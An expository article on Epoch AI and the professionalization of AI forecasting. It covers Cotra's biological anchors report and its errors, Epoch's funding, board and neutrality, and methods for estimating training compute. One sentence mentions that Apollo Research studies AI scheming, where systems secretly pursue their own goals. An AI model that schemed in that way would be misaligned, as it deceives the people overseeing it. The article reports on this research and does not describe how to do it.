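# Epoch AI and the professionalization of quantitative AI forecasting

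## AI forecasting by a grantmaker's own analysts, 2020 and 2021

Quantitative AI forecasting tries to estimate when more capable artificial intelligence will arrive, and with what probability, using measurable quantities, above all the computation used to train a model. In the 1990s, writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI roughly when that much computing power became affordable. Around 2020, the best-known forecasts came from a handful of analysts at a single grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since 2022, much of the measuring and modelling has been taken over by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that began as a volunteer spreadsheet and gets most of its money from the same grantmaker.

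That move looks like professionalization. It did not necessarily bring forecasting closer to people who know machine learning (ML), since an institute can have paid staff and a database but little contact with anyone who trains models. The work of Open Philanthropy's staff in 2020 and 2021 provides a baseline for judging both points.

### Why a grantmaker wanted dates

Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander put its funds at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in AI safety. Its staff worried about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst there who had studied electrical engineering and computer science, quantified this as the economy doubling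 in two and a half years, instead of about every 25 years as it does now.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra set out to see whether a good argument supported that figure. In an interview that Daniel Filan (2021) published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained how the answer would affect the foundation's grantmaking. If the chance within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, the foundation would move money from other causes to AI risk. It could also spend with more conviction, because the institutions and model designs that mattered would quite possibly exist already. If no plausible story put transformative AI less than 30 years away, slower work would look better, such as running programmes for high-school students or talking to the parents of future AI researchers.

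Cotra also wanted a case that would persuade people outside the foundation, so the foundation had a stake in the answer beyond its own budget.

### FLOP, scaling laws and effective compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on, step by step until the model does well on example data. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The total for a whole training run is the model's training compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Training compute varies so widely between models that forecasters describe it in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

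Effective compute combines growth in compute with algorithmic progress, which is the discovery of training methods that get the same result with less compute. If a laboratory trains a model on 10^24 FLOP this year, can use 4 × 10^24 next year, and finds a method that halves the compute needed for this year's result, next year's run is equivalent to 8 × 10^24 FLOP with this year's method. Researchers can then estimate the new model's score with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates a model's error to its compute, data and size. If error fell by a tenth with each doubling of effective compute (an invented rate), the eightfold gain, which is three doublings, would lower it by about 27%.

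### The biological anchors report

Cotra wrote "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors" (TAI is transformative AI) mostly between May 2019 and July 2020, and released it on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. It is more than 200 pages long. Most of the figures below come from Anson Ho's summary of it, Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022).

She narrowed the question of when transformative AI will arrive to the year in which a single project could afford the compute to train one transformative model. To answer it, she needed to estimate how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods and how many FLOP somebody could pay for in each later year.

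To estimate how much computation a transformative model would need, Cotra started from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible. She drew on a separate report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith about how much computation the brain performs. Its central argument is that a synapse fires about once a second and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processes inside a neuron would have to use over a thousand times more computation than a synaptic firing to change the total. Cotra subtracted perhaps one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not match a person at everything, and added about two because engineers' products tend to do worse than nature's, as she illustrated by comparing cameras with eyes. Her median was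 a model one order of magnitude larger than the brain.

Estimating the computation needed to train a model of a given size requires a number of data points, and the estimates diverge at this step. For a language model, one data point is a word and the feedback on how well the model predicted it. For a game-playing system, it may be a ten-minute match, since the winner is known only at the end. Cotra called the wait for such feedback the effective horizon length and measured it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person takes in during a second. Three of her six anchors differ only in their effective horizon length.

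| Anchor | What Cotra took as the training requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized model, feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 10^33 | 10% |
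| Neural network, medium horizon | As for short, feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for short, feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of every ancestor since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all six anchors are too low. Even the simplest, the lifetime anchor, is imprecise. Speaking to Filan, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by 30 years and got 10^24 FLOP, while Ho's summary gives about 10^27 before Cotra's adjustments and 10^28 after them.

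The budget for a year *Y* is a product of three forecasts:

affordable compute(*Y*) = spending(*Y*) × FLOP per dollar(*Y*) × algorithmic gain since 2020(*Y*)

The probability of transformative AI by year *Y* is then the share of the weighted requirement that lies below that product. The 2050 figure can be roughly reproduced by hand. Cotra projected that the largest training run would cost close to $1 trillion by then. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and if that doubled every two and a half years, it would be about 4,000 times higher by 2050, giving 4 × 10^32 physical FLOP for the run. Algorithms improving at the same pace add another factor of 4,000, for an effective total near 2 × 10^36. That exceeds the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which together have 60% of the weight, but not those of the long-horizon and evolution anchors.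 Cotra's own result was lower, partly because she assumed that hardware and algorithmic progress would level off. She put the probability at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision.

### Where the inputs came from, and how firm they were

Cotra said she weighted the anchors by judgment. She started from equal weights, then lowered the weights on the genome anchor, because nobody builds models that way, and the lifetime anchor, because models always took longer than people to learn a task. She also applied a rough market argument that if a million dollars could train a transformative model at the time, someone would already have done it. At $30 billion, she had no opinion either way. People who expected transformative AI very soon objected that this argument all but ruled out their view in advance. Equal weights gave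 a similar median but quite different chances for the next five and ten years, the part of the forecast the foundation cared about most.

The relation between model size and data came from a 2020 paper on language models by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which found that data needs grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. By the time of the interview, two more papers had corroborated the scaling results, though Cotra pointed out that they covered very similar designs. She thought the evidence was going "about as well as you might've hoped" after one year. Nobody had directly studied the effective horizon length, which she named the second most important quantity in the model, after the brain estimate.

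Cotra forecast hardware prices mostly by extrapolation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and stop falling after another six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous 75 years. She described that limit as a guess. Spending on a single training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She cited the Manhattan Project as one precedent for spending on that scale. Critics told her both that this ceiling was absurdly high and that it was far too low for such a valuable technology.

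Algorithmic progress was the weakest input, as Cotra said at the time. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends," in a passage that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the landmark 2012 classifier, and found that the newest needed 44 times less compute, a halving every 16 months. The study is based on six models. Cotra knew of one other systematic attempt, by Katja Grace in 2013, but instead of going through it in detail she relied on the reading of someone she called Paul, presumably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom she thanked by full name in 2022. She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, reasoning that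 researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but cannot yet do so for a transformative model. She expected many readers to disagree with the adjustment.

Filan had her change the inputs during the interview. With no algorithmic progress at all, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. If spending doubled every year instead of every two and a half, it rose to 25%. Making $100 billion available at the start, instead of $1 billion, raised the five-year chance from 3% to 10%. The early years of the forecast were sensitive to the numbers she had researched least. She entered all three budget trends as single values for each year, without error bars, and Marius Hobbhahn, who became one of Epoch's founders, later argued that this made the whole model overconfident.

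### Review and revision

Open Philanthropy reviewed the report internally before its release. David Roodman, a colleague of Cotra's, read a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach of averaging over six rival hypotheses. His review was added to the folder of public reviews only later, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022). Jennifer Lin's external review came out in November 2022, more than two years after the forecast. When Cotra posted the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that she had not yet incorporated all the feedback, that the numbers were in flux, and that the conclusions were not the foundation's "institutional view". The report stayed a draft, and Cotra told Filan that she was burned out on it and that some people she respected feared a polished version would attract investment into AI capabilities.

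The draft was still influential. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set limits on plausible dates. This use is more modest than estimating a median year, and easier to defend when the inputs are so uncertain.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) put the chance by 2036 at 35%, up from 15% two years earlier. The biggest change was that she now thought automating most ML research and engineering would be enough, since the resulting systems would speed up the rest. Previously she had pictured a model able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, science included. The new target made it more plausible that training on short tasks would suffice, because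 code gives quick feedback. She also found that her starting price for compute had been wrong by nearly a factor of ten.

One correction instead pushed Cotra's forecast later. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had shown that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, faster than in the Kaplan formula. Readers objected that a better training recipe can only bring AI nearer. Cotra replied that her method bases the model's size on the brain, so more data per parameter means more FLOP. The readers' objection is more persuasive to anyone who doubts that the brain is a good guide to model size. In the same discussion, a commenter cited an estimate from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year, whereas Cotra's model assumed it doubled every two and a half years.

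Sevilla's figure was early evidence of what turned out to be the largest error, the rate of algorithmic progress. In 2025 John Crox compared the forecast's inputs with data Epoch had gathered since 2020, and Astral Codex Ten reported the result. Cotra's model and a later one by her colleague Tom Davidson had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's data showed 10.7-fold, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and 3.0-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had assumed that algorithms improved only about 1.3-fold a year. Her slowing adjustment explains a little under a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale, since the 16-month halving time in her source works out at 1.7-fold a year. The rest came from relying on image classification, which was by then an easy and well-studied problem.

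People still argue about how much credit the report deserves. Alexander thinks the framework was sound and that one bad input threw off the forecast date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that estimating the compute human-level AI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The growth rates are on record and support Alexander. The compute requirement is harder to settle because nobody agrees on which model would count as having met it, though Cotra's 2022 revision moved toward the critics' view.

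### Two forecasts that needed little ML

Open Philanthropy's other forecasts from this period had little to do with machine learning. Cotra used them as sanity checks on her own. This account is based largely on what she said in her conversation with Filan.

Roodman extrapolated from the growth of the world economy over the last 5,000 or 10,000 years. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant rate, but over the long run the rate has risen, and Roodman found that a curve with a rising rate fits the history well. In its simplest form, output *Y* follows d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*), with *b* above zero, so a larger economy grows faster and output reaches infinity at a finite date. The infinity is not meant literally, but an economy doubling every two or three years would be consistent with the long record. However, the curve fits the last hundred years badly, and estimates of world output in 5000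 BC are shaky. The exercise can show that explosive growth is possible, but not how AI would cause it or whether it would.

Davidson's "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines" (2021) deliberately ignores most of what is known about AI. Cotra described it as the view of someone who went into a cave in 1950, when the field was starting, and who now knows only that nobody has built human-level AI and how many resources have gone into trying. The reasoning goes back to Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after *n* failures and no successes, is 1/(*n* + 2). After 70 failed years, the chance for the following year would be 1 in 72, or 1.4%. Davidson also accounts for the effort invested, so a period of rapidly growing research counts for more. The answer depends heavily on what one counts as an attempt, and knowing how models work does not settle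 that.

Cotra's remaining check compared her forecast with Grace's survey of machine learning researchers who had submitted papers to a leading conference. Their answers (a 50% chance by 2050 or 2060) were broadly in line with Cotra's. But small changes in wording changed the answers a lot, which made Cotra suspect that the respondents had not thought very hard about the question.

### Eight signs to look for

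The weak spots in the 2020 report arose because Cotra was one person with a deadline. She could not keep the data current, and took two years to correct her figure for the price of compute. She could not test every input, and said plainly which ones she had barely examined. Outside review was irregular and came only from people who happened to be interested. She recognized these problems, and by 2021 Open Philanthropy was paying a grantee to assemble a history of algorithms and their improvement.

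Professionalization, then, means the change from one-off reports by individuals to something that outlasts them, and four signs of it are visible from outside:

- standing data, which somebody updates between forecasts and outsiders can inspect;
- divided labour, with different people collecting data, building models and checking them;
- outside checking as a routine, by people whose jobs do not depend on the result;
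- separate governance, so that whoever pays for a forecast or acts on it does not also decide what it contains.

Division of labour was the only feature of a profession clearly present in 2020, when Carlsmith worked on the brain, Roodman on economic growth and Davidson on priors. The data was not updated after release, review was occasional, and the same foundation asked the question, employed the forecaster and spent money based on the answer.

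An organization could meet all of the above criteria and employ only economists, so its engagement with ML expertise has to be judged separately. The signs include whether its staff have built or trained models, whether it has co-authors and reviewers from ML, and whether people who train models for a living use or correct its work. Cotra, the report's only author, had a technical degree rather than a career in an ML laboratory. She did have ML advice, most clearly from Christiano, but knowledge mostly flowed one way, as she read and built on what OpenAI's researchers had published.

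Epoch AI's founders made collecting the missing data their first priority. The organization launched in 2022 with the stated aim of gathering data and building tools for the whole field of AI forecasting. Tom Davidson was one of its two named advisers.

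## From volunteer spreadsheet to research institute

Epoch AI started in 2021 as a side project by a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, eventually covering hundreds of them. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they wanted more rigor in an industry they thought ran on "hype and vibes." In early 2022 they published a paper on the computation used to train more than 100 models. Our World in Data, *The Economist* and the OECD featured the work, and the volunteers decided to turn the project into an organization.

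They founded Epoch in April 2022, and in June Open Philanthropy gave it a first grant of $1.96 million. That summer Epoch advertised two to four full-time jobs with salaries from $60,000 to $80,000, well below what an AI laboratory would pay someone who knew how to train large models.

### The founders and their fields

Epoch AI introduced seven founders in its launch announcement. Jaime Sevilla, the director, had a background in mathematics and computer science. Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director, worked on the economics of computing. He had done research at an MIT laboratory and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had led strategy at the forecasting website Metaculus. Lennart Heim studied how governments might use access to computing power to govern AI. Pablo Villalobos had worked as a software engineer, Edu Roldán maintained the website, Anson Ho had a bachelor's degree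 in physics, and Marius Hobbhahn built models of AI timelines. The team also claimed backgrounds in machine learning and statistics.

None of the seven listed a job training models at an AI laboratory. That experience mattered less than it might seem for the work they began with, because estimating a published model's training compute takes a good understanding of how training works and a lot of patient reading, and a person can have both without having run a large training job. Judging what a new training method will achieve is harder to learn from outside a laboratory, and Cotra's report had needed a lot of that judgment.

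Epoch's two named advisers, Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Neil Thompson of MIT's computer science laboratory, also came from outside AI laboratories. When Epoch announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, it listed MIT among the organizations it worked with. It later removed the name and explained in a footnote that it collaborated with individual MIT researchers but had no permission to imply a partnership with the institution. An older copy of the launch page, *Announcing Epoch*, also lists a technical adviser, Ege Erdil, then an undergraduate at Middle East Technical University.

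For almost three years Epoch's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that took legal responsibility for the project and handled much of its administration. Rethink Priorities also ran hiring rounds and visa applications for the projects it supported. There were 12 of these projects at the time of a programme description reproduced in Impala Digital's *Rethink Priorities*. In early 2025 Epoch left its sponsor and became a separate nonprofit with its own board.

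### Staff and spending

At the end of 2022 Epoch had 13 people, several of them part-time. Its *2022 impact report* gives the total as nine full-time equivalents, while another Epoch document gives 11. Epoch asked donors for $6.07 million to cover the two years from October 2023, and in April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $6.9 million.

Three years later, Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and $5 million in spending for 2025, 70% more than it spent in 2024. As it grew, the institute shifted toward shorter work. In 2025 it published 14 reports and papers, 30% fewer than the year before, and 38 short analyses built around a single chart, nearly three times as many. It also sent out 40 issues of a newsletter that it had barely started in 2024, and opened four new public databases. Readers can now find current figures on AI trends more easily than in 2020.

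Epoch had also divided up the work. Its team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, listed 22 staff in March 2026, ten of them researchers or research engineers. The rest ran the organization, built its software and website, designed its graphics or handled communications. Of the seven founders, only Sevilla, Ho and Roldán were still there.

The staff is probably larger now. In October, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief*, the institute's newsletter, that Epoch was still growing and had open jobs in research, design, product and communication. A month later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mentioned in the newsletter a "head of capabilities tracking," a post that was not on the March list. The two issues also name five researchers and managers who were not on that list, not counting David Roodman, whose case is less clear.

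### Who pays

Epoch lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. Nine of them came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark |
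| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

The last grant makes up 47.5% of the total and is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. In January 2026 Epoch had said it was raising $3 million and could make good use of another $10 million, so the grantmaker again gave more than the institute had publicly asked for, though the new grant may have to last several years.

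About 93% of the money is general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit. The funder therefore has little say over individual projects, but a decision not to renew would threaten the whole institute. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces the text of the $4.1 million grant, which Open Philanthropy made under its programme on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence."

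The other donors on the list gave about $2.2 million in total, excluding Schmidt Sciences, for which Epoch gives no figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks, gave $646,000 in two grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000. Smaller sums came from Likith Govindaiah, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Girish Sastry, Carl Shulman and Sentinel Bio, which paid for work on AI models in biology. Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the donations with stated amounts, up from about 93% before October 2026, so the institute has become more dependent on its main funder as it has grown.

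Epoch also sells its services. Its clients include:

- AI developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Blitzy;
- public bodies: the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the EU AI Office and ARIA, a British research funding agency;
- investors: Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities;
- research organizations: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the AI Index at Stanford, and EPRI, an energy research institute.

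Epoch's paid work includes private briefings, model evaluations and entire reports. Google DeepMind commissioned a study of what AI might look like in 2030, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors' money does not subsidize its clients, and that it spends any profit on its public research.

Epoch doesn't publish how much its clients pay, and the amount is hard to estimate from its other figures. It raised $10.3 million in 2025 from "donors and collaborators." Coefficient Giving's two grants that year total $8.57 million, and the other itemized donations total about $1.4 million. If Epoch counted each grant in full in the year it was made, only about $0.3 million would be left for small donors and 13 commissioned projects. That seems too little, given what those projects included, so Epoch may have spread the grants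 over several years. Epoch says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

### The board and the grantmaker's former analysts

Epoch had no directors of its own until it became independent in 2025, because its fiscal sponsor's board was responsible for it. In January 2026 the directors were Sevilla, María de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, and the March team page lists the same four. De la Lama was both chief operating officer and a board member as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *María de la Lama*. She and Sevilla are both executives, so half the board consists of people whose work the board oversees.

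The other two directors, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known AI forecasts, and both have since left the grantmaker. Davidson then worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and is now a senior research fellow at the research organization Forethought, according to Forethought's page *Tom Davidson*. Cotra works on the risk of losing control of advanced AI at METR, a client that paid Epoch to build a software engineering benchmark in 2025. According to METR's page *Ajeya Cotra*, she led the technical AI safety programme at Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main funder, in 2024 and contributed to the strategy for its AI giving in 2025. Epoch formed its board and received $8.5 million that year. Its annual report does not say when she was appointed, so it is unclear whether she was on the board while still working for Coefficient Giving.

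Cotra and Davidson have built AI forecasts and know their weak points, so few people are better placed to judge whether Epoch's data can be used to answer the questions that matter. They are in a weaker position to judge whether Epoch has become too close to the grantmaker. Adding a fifth and sixth director from outside both organizations would take little effort and address much of that concern.

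Roodman, who reviewed Cotra's draft in 2020, seems to have followed them. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2018 and was a senior adviser there, according to his profile on The Org. In October 2026 Stewart credited a new Epoch report on the falling price of AI to "researchers David Roodman and Luke Emberson". Emberson is on Epoch's staff. In the same issue Stewart introduced an outside co-author by her employer, the research centre GovAI, but gave no other employer for Roodman. This suggests that Roodman has joined Epoch, although "researcher" could also describe a contractor.

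If he has, three of the four Open Philanthropy analysts whose work shaped the forecasts of 2020 and 2021, all but Carlsmith, now hold a position at Epoch. Epoch's databases and division of labour are new, but some of the judgment behind them comes from the people who shaped those earlier forecasts.

By March 2026, two former OpenAI employees had joined Thompson as advisers to Epoch: Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance. Neither is known mainly for training models, and Epoch's clearer link with ML practitioners is through its clients. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Epoch in its 2025 survey that his company uses a method it developed with Epoch to understand the capabilities of its internal models. In 2020, knowledge had mostly passed from practitioners to forecasters.

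### From forecasting transformative AI to informing the public

In 2022 Epoch wanted "to clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed." It expected the answer to guide grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers, in that order. Its researchers planned to collect trends in machine learning as inputs for quantitative forecasts, then use the forecasts to decide which trends deserved the most attention. The plan turned Cotra's project into a research programme with more people and better data. At the end of the year Epoch added the more practical aims of finding which "levers" could influence AI progress and helping society govern the economic transition.

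The mission has since become broader and more cautious. Epoch now says it aims to help people understand what is happening in AI "from a neutral perspective," and it promises a shared scientific foundation that serves no particular agenda. The mission statement no longer mentions transformative AI. Epoch still does forecasting, mostly in its work on the economic effects of AI, but as one activity among several.

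Sevilla argues in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that people will make better decisions about AI, on average, if they all know more about it, though he expects to disagree with some of the decisions that Epoch's work will inform. Without efforts to spread it, he writes, most information about AI would stay with the few people who build it, and everyone else would learn only part of it, and late. Cotra's report mainly served one foundation's grantmaking, whereas Epoch aims to do good by improving the decisions of many people.

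Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy work, told Epoch in the same 2025 survey that timelines remain a key question for the foundation's AI grantmaking. His team was preparing a new timelines analysis and often took its parameter values from Epoch's reports. Cotra once did all of this work alone, but now Epoch measures the inputs and the foundation decides what they imply for its spending. This is healthier than the arrangement in 2020, because anyone else can take the same inputs and reach a different conclusion.

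Epoch's first public dispute was over whether it was wise to publish such numbers. A commenter on the 2022 forum announcement worried that the work could get people excited about building larger models, and pointed out that *The Economist* had featured it in an article called "The blessings of scale." Sevilla replied that the big companies already had huge incentives to invest and that Epoch's charts were unlikely to add much. He thought people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss these subjects openly. He also said that any staff member could object to a planned publication, and that the staff would then weigh the harms against the benefits and ask trusted partners for advice if they could not agree.

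When asked how often this had happened, Sevilla recalled three long discussions, none of which led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three cases in which Epoch dropped a project or cut information from an article because it did not want to draw attention to a topic. Epoch now lists "publish openly" among its commitments and says it publishes all its research by default. A default allows exceptions, and the early ones show that Epoch considered the attention its work might draw when deciding what to publish. Its hope that discussing scaling would not speed it up is hard to test, because nobody can observe how much the companies would have invested without the charts.

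### Apollo Research and Mechanize

Two groups of staff left Epoch to act on opposite beliefs about AI. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, and tests models for signs of it. Rethink Priorities, then still Epoch's sponsor, also supported Apollo in 2023. Hobbhahn's departure was in line with the concerns of Epoch's main funder.

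In 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a company that produces the data needed to train AI systems to do people's jobs. Erdil, the former undergraduate adviser, was one of his co-founders. A podcast host who interviewed them, and who disclosed that he had invested in the company, described its aim as "fully automating work." According to his summary in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu and Erdil expected human-level AI in 2045 or later, rejected the usual way of thinking about AI alignment, and found an intelligence explosion implausible, but still expected the economy to double every year or two once AI could do most work.

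People who had supported Epoch out of concern about AI risk had reason to be troubled by this. The founders of Mechanize had spent years studying what drives AI progress, at an institute funded largely by grants meant to reduce the dangers of that progress. They then used their expertise to help companies automate work sooner. This could run against what the funder wanted even if nobody misused a grant. Epoch's research benefited the public, but it also gave the researchers knowledge that they were free to use elsewhere.

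Sevilla answered that Epoch "is not a company incubator." He considers it natural for staff with different beliefs to work together while their goals match Epoch's mission and then part ways. If former employees want to make money from work they did at Epoch, the institute may negotiate a fair price with them. This addresses ownership of the work but not the larger complaint that Epoch, by staying neutral about AI progress, trains people who want to speed it up as well as people who want to make it safer. Sevilla accepts this as a drawback of employing people who disagree.

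Epoch AI's staff disagreed publicly about AI timelines before anyone left. In an Epoch podcast, Erdil and a colleague compared their timelines, which Epoch AI described as differing by a factor of two or three on important milestones. A funder that imposed its own views on the institute probably would not have ended up with a staff that disagreed this much.

### How neutral can it be?

Epoch uses "neutral" to mean, first, that it takes no position on policy. It does not lobby or make recommendations, although its staff may voice personal opinions. It does describe the consequences of policies. For example, it might estimate how many developers a rule based on training compute would affect, and point out that lawmakers would have to raise the threshold over time to keep that number small. In 2025 its staff also briefed members of the US Congress, congressional aides and British officials.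 Epoch treats this work as providing information rather than advocacy. That distinction is reasonable, but the choice of which consequences to estimate can still shape a debate.

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that people across all camps in federal policy circles trust it. The compliment deserves some weight, because trust from opponents is hard to win. But Epoch selected the testimonials it printed, and most came from people who already use its research.

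The institute is also "decidedly neutral" on whether faster AI progress would be good. It admits that some of its work may help developers, including the mathematics benchmark it built with OpenAI, its research on scaling laws and its studies of what could slow AI down. It accepts such projects if their main purpose is to improve public understanding. Someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will not consider this neutral, since a project meant to inform the public can be just as useful to the companies. Epoch replies that society will handle AI worse if only the companies understand it. How convincing this is depends on whether the public or the companies learn more from the work, which will vary by project.

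In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized the financial and staff ties of groups that offer to evaluate AI companies from within. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Borrowing a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, he asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. An arrangement can fail this test without anyone acting in bad faith. He compares this one to oil companies whose investors pay for environmental inspectors.

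His essay does not name Epoch, so it applies only by analogy, but several of the facts fit. One grantmaker supplies nearly all of Epoch's donations, two of that grantmaker's former employees sit on Epoch's board, and Epoch's clients include AI companies. An important difference is that Epoch publishes much of the data and reasoning behind its estimates, so anyone who doubts its figure for a model's training compute can go back to the sources and redo it. An evaluator working inside a company may see evidence that outsiders can't, and readers then have to rely on its independence. The objection has more force where outsiders cannot repeat Epoch's work, as with private benchmarks and confidential advice.

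Paid work creates similar difficulties. In 2025 xAI and Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch to evaluate their models' mathematical ability, while Epoch was also publishing independent comparisons of the leading models. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish, prefers projects with public results, and discloses its sponsors. It also hesitated in 2025 to test models before their release, because the companies might require confidentiality agreements that would prevent it from sharing what it learned. These rules came partly from Epoch's mistake of disclosing OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark only to contributors who asked. Sevilla admitted the error and promised to inform all contributors in future.

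Epoch invests some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. The stocks are meant as a hedge. If AI advances quickly, they should rise and give Epoch more money when its work matters most. But Epoch then gains financially when the AI industry does well, while also publishing forecasts about that industry and selling research to investors. A single report is unlikely to move a large chipmaker's share price, so market manipulation is less of a concern than staff having a reason to prefer one answer to another. Epoch discloses the policy but not the size of its holdings or which companies they include, so readers cannot judge how strong that reason is.

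## The database of training compute

Epoch's oldest product is the volunteers' spreadsheet, which records how much computation developers used to train each model. Developers often leave that number out of their papers, so the volunteers first had to learn how to estimate it.

### Counting operations and counting chip time

Epoch AI's founders started from two methods that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had introduced in OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". The founders' Epoch AI paper *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains both methods in enough detail for other people to repeat them.

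Operation counting starts from the model's design. For each piece of training data, the computer makes a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass over one token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

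training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by 6 gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule needs adjusting for some designs. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count.

The chip-time method ignores the design and looks at the hardware:

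training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's published peak speed that it actually reaches during training, when it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second, and Epoch cites a 2021 study by David Patterson and colleagues that put GPT-3's utilization at 25%. At that rate one V100 performs 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP a day, so 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 117,000 chip-days, or about 12 days on 10,000 chips. Because this calculation starts from the total found by counting operations, it shows only that the total implies a run of believable size. An estimate made from chip-days also depends on the utilization assumed. For the same number of chip-days, Epoch's default of 30% for large language models would raise the estimate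 by a fifth.

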